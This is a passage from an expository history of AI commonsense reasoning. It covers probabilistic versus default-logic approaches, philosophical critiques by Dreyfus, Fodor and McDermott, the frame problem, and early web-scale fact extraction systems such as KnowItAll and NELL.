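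### Retraction without a special logic

In the same year, Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* argued that the many new schemes for uncertain reasoning were unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". He defined a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes a proposition, given particular evidence. On this definition, a proposition's probability depends on the evidence and can rise or fall as more comes in. Cheeseman thought the default "all birds fly unless proved otherwise" should be replaced with "most birds fly", which counts as one piece of evidence about whether a particular bird flies.

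Suppose that 950 out of 1,000 birds fly, and that 20 of the 1,000 are penguins, none of which fly. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, the probability that he flies is 95%. If we learn that he is a penguin, it drops to zero. The two probabilities don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different information, so we don't have to delete either one. In general, the probability of B given A can be high even when the probability of B given both A and C is zero.

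A disadvantage of probability is that a reasoner has to combine all the relevant evidence, because any further piece could change the answer, whereas in logic a single proof settles a question. Bar-Hillel's question about relevance therefore applies to probability as well.

### The sprinkler and the rain

Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, found a more specific fault in the default logics. Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, pointed out that almost every default either predicts an effect from a cause or suggests a cause for an effect. Consider one of each:

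- If the sprinkler was on last night, the grass is wet.
- If the grass is wet, it rained last night.

Consider two reasonable defaults: if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet, and if the grass is wet, it rained. Suppose we know only that the sprinkler was on. A program using Reiter's default logic concludes that the grass is wet, and then that it rained. Nothing contradicts either step, so the theory's only extension contains both conclusions. But the sprinkler already accounts for the wet grass, so the program has no good reason to conclude that it rained.

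Pearl thought it inadequate to repair the rule by adding an exception, so that wet grass suggests rain unless the sprinkler was on, because every such rule would need an unmanageable list of exceptions. A car that won't start probably has a dead battery, unless the starter has burned out, someone has pulled the spark plugs or the tank is empty. People don't store these conditions with the rule. They recognise a burned-out starter as a rival explanation because it would cause the car not to start. If someone's wife reports that the car won't start, her report also makes the failure more likely to be true, but it doesn't cause the failure, so it supports the conclusion that the battery is dead.

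Pearl suggested labelling each default as causal or evidential, and each belief by how the program reached it. A belief that rests only on a causal prediction can lead to further predictions but must not trigger an evidential rule. If the program infers wet grass from the sprinkler, it can then predict wet shoes but cannot infer rain. If it infers wet grass from wet shoes, it can look for a cause.

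The labels do not determine what to conclude when we know that the sprinkler was on and also see that the grass is wet. Pearl showed that the answer depends on the strength of the causal rule. A car without spark plugs certainly won't start, so once we know they are missing, a failed start gives us no reason to suspect the battery. But having a professor of English as a father makes a boy only somewhat more likely to be able to read, so if a test shows that he can, we should still conclude that he is probably over seven. Pearl thought that even a rough grading of strengths would capture most of the benefit.

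A Bayesian network represents the strengths with numbers. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the sprinkler case, arrows run from "rain" and "sprinkler" to "wet grass". For illustration, suppose that it rains on 20% of nights and that the sprinkler runs on 10%, independently of the rain. The grass gets wet with probability 99% if both occur, 90% if only one does, and 5% if neither does, for instance because of dew. Over 10,000 nights, we would expect:

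| | Nights | Nights with wet grass |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and sprinkler | 200 | 198 |
| Rain only | 1,800 | 1,620 |
| Sprinkler only | 800 | 720 |
| Neither | 7,200 | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,898 |

If we see only that the grass is wet, the night is one of the 2,898 in the last column. It rained on 1,818 of them, so the probability of rain rises from 20% to 63%, which corresponds to the default "wet grass suggests rain".

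If we know only that the sprinkler was on, the night is one of 1,000. The grass was wet on 918 of these, so we should expect wet grass. But it rained on only 200 of them, so the probability of rain is still 20%, and we no longer chain the two defaults to conclude that it rained.

If we see the wet grass and then learn that the sprinkler was on, 918 nights remain, with rain on 198 of them. The probability of rain falls from 63% to 22%, close to its value before we saw the grass. Researchers call this *explaining away*. Learning about the sprinkler removes most of the reason to believe it rained, though rain is still possible. The calculation gives this result without anyone having to write an exception for sprinklers into a rule about rain.

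Networks also reduce the number of probabilities needed. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million entries. If no variable has more than three direct causes, a network needs at most 160. This reduction depends on independence assumptions, such as the one between the sprinkler and the rain, which would be wrong for a household that waters the lawn only in dry weather. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact calculation in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, so using probability does not guarantee fast reasoning either.

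### The lottery paradox

One way to turn a network's probabilities into conclusions like those of a default logic is to accept any proposition that is probable enough. Cheeseman recommended something like this as a reasonable compromise, in which a program treats a proposition as certain if its probability is close enough to 1, and then reasons logically.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg described the difficulty in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If we accept everything with a probability above 99%, we accept that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. Together these imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts what we know. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because we can always imagine a larger lottery.

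The lottery paradox is a problem for anyone who wants to use probable conclusions as premises. It does not refute probability theory, because someone who only places bets can keep the probabilities without accepting any conclusion as true. Default logic avoids the contradiction. If "this ticket loses" is a default for every ticket, there are 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner. But a cautious reasoner then draws no conclusion about any ticket, and cannot express that its own ticket will almost certainly lose.

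Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, note that a fixed threshold violates other principles they consider basic. One is that learning something we already expected should not make us withdraw a conclusion. Suppose that 90 out of 100 birds fly, 90 nest in trees, and 80 do both. With a threshold of 90%, we expect a bird to fly, and we also expect it to nest in a tree. When we learn that it does fly, the probability that it nests in a tree falls to 80 out of 90, or 89%, so we have to give up that conclusion.

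### Defaults as probabilities close to 1

The philosopher Ernest Adams had already studied a reading of "if A, then B" that avoids these failures, although he was interested in ordinary conditional sentences rather than AI. Write A ⇒ B for "if A, normally B". On Adams's reading, a set of defaults entails A ⇒ B if we can make the probability of B given A as close to 1 as we like by making the probabilities of all the defaults close enough to 1. More exactly, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that whenever each default has a probability of at least 1 − δ, the conclusion has a probability of at least 1 − ε. (The condition of each default must itself have a probability above zero.)

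In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the tickets' chances of losing cannot all exceed 99.9%, so under this definition we cannot treat "this ticket loses" as a default for every ticket.

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor approached the matter from logic. They asked which rules any sensible system of defaults should obey, and called their central set System P:

- **Reflexivity:** A ⇒ A.
- **Left Logical Equivalence:** If A and B are logically equivalent, they have the same normal consequences.
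- **Right Weakening:** If A ⇒ B, and B logically implies C, then A ⇒ C.
- **And:** If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then A ⇒ (B and C).
- **Or:** If A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C, then (A or B) ⇒ C.
- **Cautious Monotonicity:** If A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C, then (A and B) ⇒ C.

The last rule allows us to add a premise only if we would have expected it anyway. Kraus and colleagues proved that these rules describe a reasoner who ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and accepts A ⇒ B if B holds in all the most normal situations where A holds. Although this account contains no numbers, Lehmann and Magidor confirmed in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that System P yields exactly the same conclusions as Adams's probabilities for any finite, consistent set of defaults.

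System P gives the right answer about penguins. The defaults are that penguins are birds, that penguins do not fly, and that birds fly. From the first two, Cautious Monotonicity yields the conclusion that something that is both a penguin and a bird normally does not fly. To reach the opposite conclusion from "birds fly", we would have to add "penguin" as a premise, which the rule allows only if birds are normally penguins. In fact, the system can prove that they are not:

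1. A bird that is a penguin normally does not fly. By Right Weakening, it is normally true of such a bird that it either is not a penguin or does not fly.
2. The same is trivially true of a bird that is not a penguin.
3. Every bird is one or the other, so by the Or rule, birds in general normally either are not penguins or do not fly.
4. Birds normally fly. By And and Right Weakening, birds are normally not penguins.

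Reiter's logic needed a hand-written exception to conclude that a penguin doesn't fly, but System P reaches that conclusion without one because it prefers the more specific default. Probability explains this preference. If 99% of birds fly and almost no penguins do, then penguins make up at most about 1% of birds, so what is true of birds in general is weak evidence about penguins.

The guarantee holds only as the probabilities approach 1, and real defaults are not that reliable. If ten defaults about the same thing each hold 95% of the time, the And rule lets us conclude that all ten hold, but the probability that they all do may be as low as 50%.

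### Red birds and short Swedes

System P is also too cautious. Given only that birds fly, it cannot conclude that red birds fly. Red birds could be so rare that almost all birds fly even though no red bird does. Cautious Monotonicity does not help, because we have no reason to expect a bird to be red. A reasoner limited to System P would therefore lose its conclusion that a bird flies when it learned an irrelevant detail such as the bird's color.

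Lehmann and Magidor therefore wanted a stronger rule, Rational Monotonicity: if A ⇒ C, and we do not have A ⇒ not-B, then (A and B) ⇒ C. New information should not remove a conclusion unless we had expected that information to be false. For example, birds normally fly, and nothing leads us to expect that a bird is not red, so we conclude that red birds normally fly.

Many sets of conclusions satisfy this rule. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the conclusions common to all of them are exactly those of System P, so requiring the rule adds no conclusions by itself. They had to choose one set, which they called the *rational closure*. Pearl published his own version, System Z, in 1990.

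A program can sort the defaults "birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" into levels. It first treats each default as a rule without exceptions. A bird that flies and is not a penguin breaks none of the three rules, so "birds fly" goes on the bottom level. Any penguin breaks at least one of them, so the two defaults about penguins go up a level. In a larger set, the program would repeat the test with the remaining defaults. To answer a question about something, the program uses all the defaults if that thing can satisfy them. If not, it discards the bottom level and tries again.

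A red bird can satisfy all three defaults if it flies and is not a penguin, so the program concludes that it flies. A red penguin cannot satisfy all three, so the program discards "birds fly" and concludes from the remaining defaults that the penguin does not fly. Colour does not affect either conclusion, even though no rule states that it is irrelevant.

The method also takes less computation than Reiter's logic. For n defaults, it needs on the order of n² consistency checks, without searching through combinations of defaults. For simple if-then rules, its running time is polynomial.

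However, discarding a whole level also removes defaults that still apply. If we add that birds have wings, this default joins "birds fly" on the bottom level. The program discards both for a penguin, so it cannot conclude that penguins have wings. McCarthy's circumscription handles this case by using separate aspects of abnormality.

Lehmann and Magidor defended the caution with another example. Most Swedes are tall and blond, and Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure draws no conclusion about his hair. They argued that if most short Swedes turn out to be blond, someone can easily add that default. But if the program had assumed that short Swedes are normally blond and only half of them were, no default would correct the mistake, since "short Swedes are normally not blond" would be false too. This defence is reasonable for hair colour but less so for penguins' wings, because a builder would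 have to re-enter much of what is true of birds for every unusual kind of bird, and defaults were supposed to save that work.

### The logicists' replies

The logicists' most persistent objection concerned where the numbers would come from. Some versions of it rested on a mistake. The builders of one medical expert system had found a doctor who agreed that certain observations supported streptococcus with a strength of 0.7, but who was uneasy about the implication that they also counted against it with a strength of 0.3. The builders concluded that these strengths were not probabilities. Cheeseman replied that they had ignored the probability of streptococcus before the observations. If this was 1%, the observations had raised it to 70% and lowered the probability against it from 99% to 30%.

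Cheeseman was less convincing about where the initial probabilities should come from. Without other information, he advised treating all possibilities as equally likely. But his example of a ship lost in the Atlantic shows that this depends on how the possibilities are chosen. If equal areas of ocean are equally likely, then equal bands of latitude are not, because the ocean is wider in some places than in others. Cheeseman concluded that complex cases required careful analysis of each problem. That is good advice for a statistician working on one problem, but a program with common sense constantly has to deal with new situations. He also wanted programs to learn probabilities from data instead of asking experts, who gave inconsistent estimates. Language models later learned probabilities from data on a vast scale, though for words rather than events.

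A network must also be given its variables. The lawn network has none for a burst pipe or a neighbour's hose. The 5% chance that the grass is wet without rain or the sprinkler can cover these causes, but the network cannot identify either of them as an explanation. This supports McCarthy's objection that probabilities come too late in the reasoning. Someone must first decide what the possibilities are, and people rely largely on common sense to do that.

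Other critics denied that defaults are about frequency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Asher and Francis Pelletier argued that "birds fly" could remain true even if a freak accident had left every surviving bird unable to fly. "Most birds fly" would then be false, so Cheeseman's translation changes the meaning. According to the encyclopedia, people also ignore possibilities for reasons other than improbability, such as the effort of thinking further or the fact that nobody would blame them for the omission. Doyle (1988) argued in *On Universal Theories of Defaults* that default rules partly express preferences among possible sets of conclusions. Probabilists can accommodate some of this by combining probabilities with utilities, which measure how much each outcome matters, but doing so concedes that probability alone is not enough.

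### Where the dispute stood by 2000

By then, probability had proved the better approach for many practical purposes. For diagnosis and other tasks with uncertain evidence and a known set of variables, probabilistic networks could weigh conflicting evidence in a way that default logics could not. Defaults remained useful where the rules were conventions or policies, or where a program had to commit to a plan.

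The two sides had moved closer together on theory. Pearl and Hector Geffner proposed System P as the conservative core of a default reasoning system, so researchers from both camps now shared a minimum set of rules. *Causal Default Reasoning* used ideas from Bayesian networks to explain which defaults should take priority when causes are involved. *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) combined rules of different firmness with a logic for drawing definite conclusions. It replaced exact probabilities with orders of magnitude, which are easier to estimate. *Causal reasoning from almost first principles* (Bochman, 2024) derived a single theory that covers both Pearl's account of causality and several of the non-monotonic logics.

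Researchers had not agreed on how far to go beyond System P. Fahiem Bacchus and his colleagues observed in the early 1990s that most theories could not both prefer more specific defaults and ignore irrelevant information. They proposed a method based on statistics that did both. Lehmann and Magidor doubted that any one answer would suit every situation. They also expected a useful collection of defaults to be very large, and left open where the knowledge would come from.

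## The case that common sense cannot be written down as axioms

McCarthy, Lenat and Cheeseman disagreed about how a program should represent knowledge, but all three expected that knowledge to consist of explicit statements, with or without numbers attached. The philosopher Dreyfus (1992) argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that this expectation was the mistake. He had been criticising AI since 1965, drawing on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He conceded that nobody had proved that a machine could not get common sense from facts and rules, but he saw no reason to expect that one could, because he thought common sense was mostly a skill.

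### Skill and the body

According to Dreyfus, someone who walks into a familiar kind of room does not work out what matters from facts like "rooms have walls". He has a sense of what matters from years of crawling and walking around rooms. He ignores the dust unless he is a janitor, and the windows unless the room is hot. In a seventeenth-century nobleman's drawing room, he might know many facts and still have no idea what to pay attention to or how to act.

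Dreyfus took his account of skill from his brother Stuart. In it, a beginner at chess follows rules about features that anyone can identify out of context, such as the balance of material. With experience, the player starts to notice features that depend on the position, such as a weakness on the king side, and later sees at once which way the game is going. A grandmaster simply sees the move. Feigenbaum had argued that people who tie their shoelaces still unconsciously follow the rule they once learned. Dreyfus replied that this was like saying that cyclists who learned with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

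Critics fairly objected that Dreyfus had described how expertise feels rather than what produces it. A grandmaster may follow rules without being aware of them, and the example of training wheels shows only that he need not be following any. Dreyfus admitted that he had no convincing alternative mechanism until the 1980s, when researchers revived neural networks, which learn from examples of situations and responses without being given rules. Chess also turned out to be a poor example for him. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through positions and scoring them. Unlike a room, though, a chessboard has rules that fix in advance what can happen on it.

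Dreyfus found better examples in social life. The anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu described a society in which people must return gifts, but immediately handing back an identical object insults the giver. The return gift must be different and come later, and members of the society easily judge how different and how much later for each occasion. A master of the custom can even give a new sort of present that everyone afterwards recognises as exactly right. Lenat wanted Cyc to learn by reading, but Dreyfus argued that a database without this skill would not understand stories about such innovations.

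But Bourdieu's description of the custom is a default, and so are the remarks about janitors and hot rooms, so people can evidently write down some pieces of a skill. Dreyfus needed to show that no collection of such pieces would be enough.

### The regress of rules

Suppose a program knows millions of facts and has to understand a sentence that someone utters in a particular situation. Dreyfus described what it would have to do. It would classify the situation, search for facts that could matter in situations of that type, and then deduce which of them matter now. Each step takes rules. Lenat planned to add further knowledge about when to use which knowledge, but Dreyfus called such rules "just more meaningless facts" that might make matters worse. His argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

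1. A rule does nothing until something determines that it applies to the present situation.
2. If a second rule determines this, something must determine that the second rule applies.
3. If that takes a third rule, the series never ends.
4. People do apply rules, so at some point they must apply one without consulting another.
5. At that point they rely on skill, which does not consist of rules.

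The first four steps refute the view that understanding consists entirely of stated rules, but programmers do not hold that view. A computer applies a rule because its circuits carry out an instruction, without looking up a further rule that tells it to. In answer set programming, a solver applies a rule when the conditions match what it has already derived, and this matching is mechanical. The regress therefore stops at a mechanical process rather than at bodily skill, so the fifth step does not follow.

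A weaker argument survives. The solver can only match symbols, so somebody has to ensure that the symbol for "occasion for a gift" appears on the right occasions. The conditions for that may be as open-ended as the obstacles in the qualification problem. Whether a manageable set of conditions works often enough is an empirical question, which the regress argument cannot settle. Dreyfus had some evidence from programs of the time, which took longer to find the relevant facts and rules as they were given more of them, whereas people who know more about a subject find relevant information more easily. He inferred that people store and retrieve knowledge quite differently.

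Dreyfus also thought that readers draw on their bodies. Lenat had asked what "it" refers to in "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", and how the answer changes if the second sentence says that she smashed it or pressed her nose up against it. Dreyfus suggested that readers imagine themselves in Mary's place. In a television programme that set him against Lenat, the other side cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but she had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings, a body that moved around in the world and skill in dealing with people, and that she might have needed these to learn anything from the books.

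Language models are a more direct test of this than Madeleine was, because they have no body and many of them learn almost entirely from text. Their success with such pronouns counts against the idea that a reader needs a body to get the answer right, though one can object that people with bodies wrote the text. The models also support the other half of Dreyfus's view, because nobody produced this ability by writing down the rules.

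### Robots without a model of the world

Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots to try to show that explicit knowledge was unnecessary. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he rejected the usual design, in which a robot perceives, updates a model of the world, makes a plan and acts. His robots instead had layers of behaviour, each of which connected sensors to motors by itself. In an early robot called Allen, the lowest layer moved the robot away from obstacles that its sonar detected, the second made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. The higher layers could override the lower ones, but the lower ones kept running.

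A later robot, Herbert, roamed the laboratory's offices and collected soda cans. Its behaviours coordinated more by sensing physical changes than by sending each other messages. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search. When sensors on the arm found a can, the arm moved the hand until the can was between its fingers. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close. A six-legged robot, Genghis, walked over rough ground and followed people by their body heat.

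Such robots avoid the logical frame problem. Herbert kept no description of the office, so it had nothing to update when someone moved a chair. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model. He also noted that evolution took about three billion years to produce insects and only a few hundred million more to produce people. He inferred that moving and perceiving were the hard part, and that reasoning and language would be fairly simple once a machine could do both.

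Philip Agre and David Chapman worked on a related idea at the same laboratory. Their programs Pengi and Sonja played computer games without an internal model of the game's world. The programs represented each thing by its role for the player, as in "the cup I am drinking from", which refers to different cups at different times. Dreyfus welcomed this approach as an application of Heidegger but found its account of relevance unsatisfying. The programs attended only to relevant things because a programmer had decided beforehand what could be relevant. Herbert had the same limitation because its builders designed its sensors and reflexes around soda cans.

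David Kirsh's reply to Brooks, *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirsh accepted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that a creature without concepts is limited in what it can do. Planning and language are largely about absent things, including events that never happen. McCarthy's traveller cannot see the airport from his desk, and he has to think of his keys before he is standing beside a locked car. A reader of the story about Jane and Jack has no piggy bank to inspect. Brooks's robots did not deal with absent things, and his argument from evolution includes no mechanism by which they would have started to.

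### A logicist changes his mind

McDermott's criticism was harder for logicists to dismiss because he had been one of them. In the 1970s he had defended formal semantics because it commits a researcher to something definite. If an expression means that an object was actually transferred, other people can judge whether a program's inferences from it are true. In 1987 he published *A Critique of Pure Reason*, which attacked the logicists. Reichgelt (1987) listed its targets as Hayes, McCarthy, Robert Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs "and indeed Drew McDermott himself".

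Logicists such as Hayes wanted to write the axioms before any program, so they needed a way to judge the axioms without running one. The obvious test is whether the conclusions people draw follow from the axioms. But McDermott now thought that "very few interesting inferences are deductions" (quoted in *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*). People who see an empty soda cup guess at how it came to be empty, and they adopt plans without proving that the plans will work. If most inferences are like these, checking what follows deductively from a set of axioms tells researchers little about how good the axioms are, and they have no other test until they write a program.

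McDermott considered several solutions and found none adequate. One was non-monotonic logic, but he and Hanks had just reported the Yale shooting result about it. Another was a meta-theory, a second theory that tells the program how to use the first. He objected that if there are no limits on what such a theory may do, the people writing it "might as well admit" that they are programming.

The journal *Computational Intelligence* printed replies with the article. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, raised the comparison with disillusioned Communists who become more anti-Communist than any born conservative, but thought McDermott too reasonable for it to fit. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, agreed that most reasoning is not deductive. He argued that any set of beliefs implies countless conclusions, most of them useless, and that which ones are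 worth drawing depends on what the reasoner wants. Two agents with the same beliefs could therefore be intelligent or stupid, depending on their motivations. But Doyle thought McDermott had given up too much, because one could still specify a mind before programming it, as long as the specification covered its preferences and plans as well as its beliefs.

Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, complained that McDermott had not gone far enough. They argued that logic can show that a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't help anyone find it or compare it with others. One of McDermott's examples was whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain, which takes some knowledge of topology, geometry and materials. Logicists hoped that theories of each would work together if they were all written in the same language. Bobrow and Stefik denied that knowledge can be combined so easily.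 In their experience with expert systems, people checked knowledge by building a program, letting an expert interact with it, comparing the two, adding what was missing and repeating the process. Hayes had feared that people would get distracted by the programming and neglect the knowledge, but Bobrow and Stefik blamed any such neglect on the people involved.

Hewitt (1986), in *Metacritique of McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, thought that the root problem was contradiction. One theory might imply that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant would be safe on July 1, 1987, and another that it would not. Similarly, a company has reason to raise a price to increase profit, and reason not to because it could lose market share. Hewitt considered deduction extremely useful within each small theory, but held that people resolve conflicts between theories by debate and negotiation. Default logic can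 represent such a conflict, as in Nixon's case, but someone must still choose between the two extensions.

McCarthy's files contain a point-by-point response, *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), which he evidently wrote himself and did not publish in that form. He conceded several points:

- The inference from the soda cup includes something other than deduction.
- Nobody had succeeded in writing down what people know apart from how they use it, because nobody had a general enough formalism.
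- Even the formal theories of toy worlds still had serious unsolved problems.
- Hayes's manifesto was on the wrong track, because its basic notion, a tube through space and time, encumbered most everyday reasoning about physical things.

But McCarthy did not accept that deduction was marginal. When people plan, they reason within a simplified model of their situation, and this reasoning is very like proving that the plan will work. They need other kinds of reasoning to decide whether the model fits. For example, one can find the height of a building by dropping a barometer off it, timing the fall and applying the formula for falling bodies. The formula is enough to calculate the height from the time, but one needs common sense to choose the formula and decide what to time.

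In his notes, McCarthy also called logic "the only game in town" and bet that anyone who devised another general formalism for common sense would end up reintroducing most of logic. *The Role of Logic in Knowledge Representation and Commonsense Reasoning* (Moore, 1982) had given a reason to think so. Programs often have incomplete information about a situation, for instance that the keys are in one of two drawers but not which, and only systems based on formal logic had dealt with the resulting problems. The bet was reasonable in 1986. Language models do not strictly refute it, since nobody devised them as a formalism, but they did turn out to be an alternative to logic.

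By the end of the exchange, even McCarthy agreed that useful thought includes much besides deduction. The two sides still disagreed about whether anyone could usefully write down the knowledge first.

### Whether knowledge can be separated from its use

In *Rigor mortis*, a reply to the logicist Nils Nilsson, Birnbaum (1991) sided with McDermott. He credited the logicists for insisting that the content of knowledge matters more than the details of the program, but he objected to their hope of describing that content without regard to its use.

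Birnbaum's evidence was QA3, a program Cordell Green described in 1969 that solved problems by proving theorems. On harder tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle or writing a sorting program, QA3's success depended on how Green had formulated the axioms. It also wasted effort by trying facts about the problem where it needed facts about the programming language, and Green considered telling it when to use each kind. Birnbaum concluded that logically equivalent axioms are not always equally useful. A logicist could answer that equivalent axioms mean the same thing and that the theorem prover was at fault. That answer defends the claim about meaning, but not McCarthy's hope that programmers could use a commonsense database without knowing how it expressed its facts.

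Birnbaum also argued that a single error that makes a knowledge base inconsistent makes all of it formally meaningless, because there is then no situation in which all its sentences are true. As Birnbaum understood him, McCarthy answered at a workshop in 1987 that one could qualify every belief with "unless abnormal", join all the conflicting theories and apply circumscription. Birnbaum thought that nobody would then know what the combined theory implied, and the four axioms about the gun had already surprised the experts.

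Birnbaum proposed starting with an approximate theory of the knowledge and a preliminary program, and refining both together. This is close to what Bobrow and Stefik recommended. Yet he also thought it worth pretending that knowledge could be specified separately, because people who believed this had produced useful work. He thought a project like Hayes's could supply a first draft, but that it was a mistake to spend years perfecting the draft's formal properties.

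### The wide frame problem

Green's trouble with QA3 and Dreyfus's point about retrieval both concern how to find the relevant facts. This is the frame problem in its wide sense, and Hayes was annoyed that philosophers had borrowed the name for it.

The best-known illustration is from Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984). A robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb that will soon go off. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The robot knew that the bomb was also on the wagon, but had not worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is still deducing other effects when the bomb explodes. They then teach a third robot to distinguish relevant consequences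 from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, busy ignoring thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant, when the bomb explodes.

Solving the logical frame problem does not solve the problem these robots face. Reiter's successor state axioms let a designer state briefly what pulling a wagon changes, and they imply that the walls stay the same colour, but they do not determine whether the robot should spend time deriving that. A planner can narrow the search by working backwards from its goal, which does not involve the walls. This works when the designers have listed everything that could matter, but common sense is supposed to cover the cases where they have not.

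Jerry Fodor thought that the problem might be beyond any known kind of computation. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he pointed out that anything a person knows may bear on any question. Even botany could matter to astronomy, if somebody found the connection. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends on the whole set of beliefs, for example on which alternative would leave that set simplest. A conventional program operates only on the symbols given to it at each step. It cannot examine everything it has stored before each decision, and choosing well which part to examine already requires the judgement of relevance that needed explaining.

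Fodor also doubted that the logical problem was as separate as logicians believed. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, so a single action changes an enormous number of facts. Reiter's method assumes that relatively few actions affect each fluent, and it works because a person with common sense chose the fluents and left out fridgeons.

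Fodor's argument shows that a program cannot be certain of finding every relevant fact unless it checks everything it knows. But people can't be certain of this either. They forget their keys when they leave home, and scientists, whose reasoning was Fodor's model for belief in general, have taken centuries to notice some connections. A machine with common sense would only need to overlook relevant facts about as rarely as people do, and Fodor did not show that this is impossible.

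Murray Shanahan, whose theory of egg cracking belonged to the logicist tradition, answered Fodor in a 2005 paper with the psychologist Bernard Baars. They argued that Fodor had imagined one central process that must fetch whatever is relevant. In Baars's global workspace theory, many specialised processes run at once, so no single process has to look through everything. Each receives what the workspace is broadcasting and, if it has something to contribute, competes to broadcast that next. In Dennett's story, a process that deals with explosives could respond to the idea of moving the wagon while others were still considering the battery. Shanahan and Baars also pointed to computer models of analogy as evidence that a program can draw on remote knowledge without an impossible amount of searching. They explain how such a search could be fast, but say less about how a specialised process would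 recognise that its own knowledge matters in an unfamiliar situation.

### Whether language models escape it

Dreyfus and Fodor both died in 2017, just before the first large language models, so others must apply their arguments to these models. A language model stores what it has learned in the numerical strengths of its connections, and it computes each word from the preceding text without searching a list of stored sentences. The amount of arithmetic depends on the size of the model and the length of the text, not on how many of the facts it has learned are irrelevant. A model that reasons step by step can waste steps on side issues, but unlike Dennett's third robot, it does not have to rule out each irrelevant fact before it can act.

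Fodor had expected no help from neural networks. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he argued that the same belief may be central to one theory and unimportant in another, whereas a unit in a network is defined by its fixed place in that network. This argument is strongest against networks that use one unit for each belief. Language models spread knowledge over many units, and the same word can affect the result differently in different contexts.

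A follower of Dreyfus would object instead that a language model has no body to give it needs, feelings or projects, which Dreyfus thought were what made things relevant to people. But the people who wrote the model's training text had all of these, and what they chose to mention is evidence of what mattered to them. How much a model can do with that evidence depends on how well it handles situations that few people have written about.

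Fodor's point about the whole set of beliefs is harder to answer. A trained model's connections normally stay fixed while people use it, so a new fact in a conversation can influence the answers that follow but does not revise everything else the model has learned. A limit on computation ensures that the model will answer, but it may still fail to take the right facts into account, like Dennett's first robot, which acted promptly and overlooked a bomb that it knew was there.

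## The case for learning common sense from data

Logicists, Cyc's staff and advocates of probability had all asked how to state what people know, while researchers who worked with large collections of text asked how a machine could acquire that knowledge. Lenat had concluded in 1987 that a program would need a great deal of knowledge before it could learn much by reading. Several groups later tried learning from text with programs that started with almost none.

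### Harvesting facts from the web

Etzioni, Cafarella and colleagues (2004), in *Web-Scale Information Extraction in KnowItAll*, described a program that collected facts by looking for phrases in which people list examples. To find cities, KnowItAll took these steps:

1. It put the plural of "city" into a general template to get the search phrase "cities such as".
2. It sent the phrase to search engines and downloaded the pages they returned.
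3. From a sentence about tours to "cities such as Paris, Nice, and Monte Carlo", it extracted the three names.
4. It checked each name by counting search results. If "city of Liege" was common relative to "Liege", then Liege was probably a city.

In four days on one machine, the program extracted 54,753 facts about cities, states, countries, actors and films. To apply its patterns correctly, it had to identify the head word of each phrase, because "China is a country in Asia" names a country but "Garth Brooks is a country singer" doesn't.

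NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, ran continuously at Carnegie Mellon University from January 2010. Its builders gave it a few hundred categories and relations, with about a dozen examples of each. NELL learned which phrases tend to surround the examples, used those phrases to find more examples, and then retrained on what it had found. By January 2015, according to Davis and Marcus, it had 89 million candidate facts, about 2 million of them rated high-confidence.

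Some of NELL's high-confidence beliefs were absurd. It gave 90% confidence to the claim that "illustrations of swollen lymph nodes" was a lymph node, and nearly 100% to the claim that "Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch" was a scientist. Its coverage was also uneven, with 9,047 amphibians and no poems. Retraining could entrench a mistake. After NELL learned that phrases ending in "layer" name positions in a sports team, it accepted "cloud layer" as one and had no easy way to detect the error. Another program of this kind, asked what is located in wood, returned some cabins, a cemetery and the Lewis and Clark Law Review, because it did not distinguish wood the material from a wood meaning a forest.

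Anyone with common sense would reject these facts at once, which is roughly what Lenat had predicted. The correct facts didn't help much either, because most were the kind found in an encyclopedia, such as that Liege is a city. A child doesn't need to know such facts to understand why Jane shakes her piggy bank.

### Asking people for what texts leave out

People seldom write down what everyone knows, and researchers call the resulting distortion *reporting bias*. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". A program that treated frequency in text as frequency in the world would rank murder as more common than breathing.

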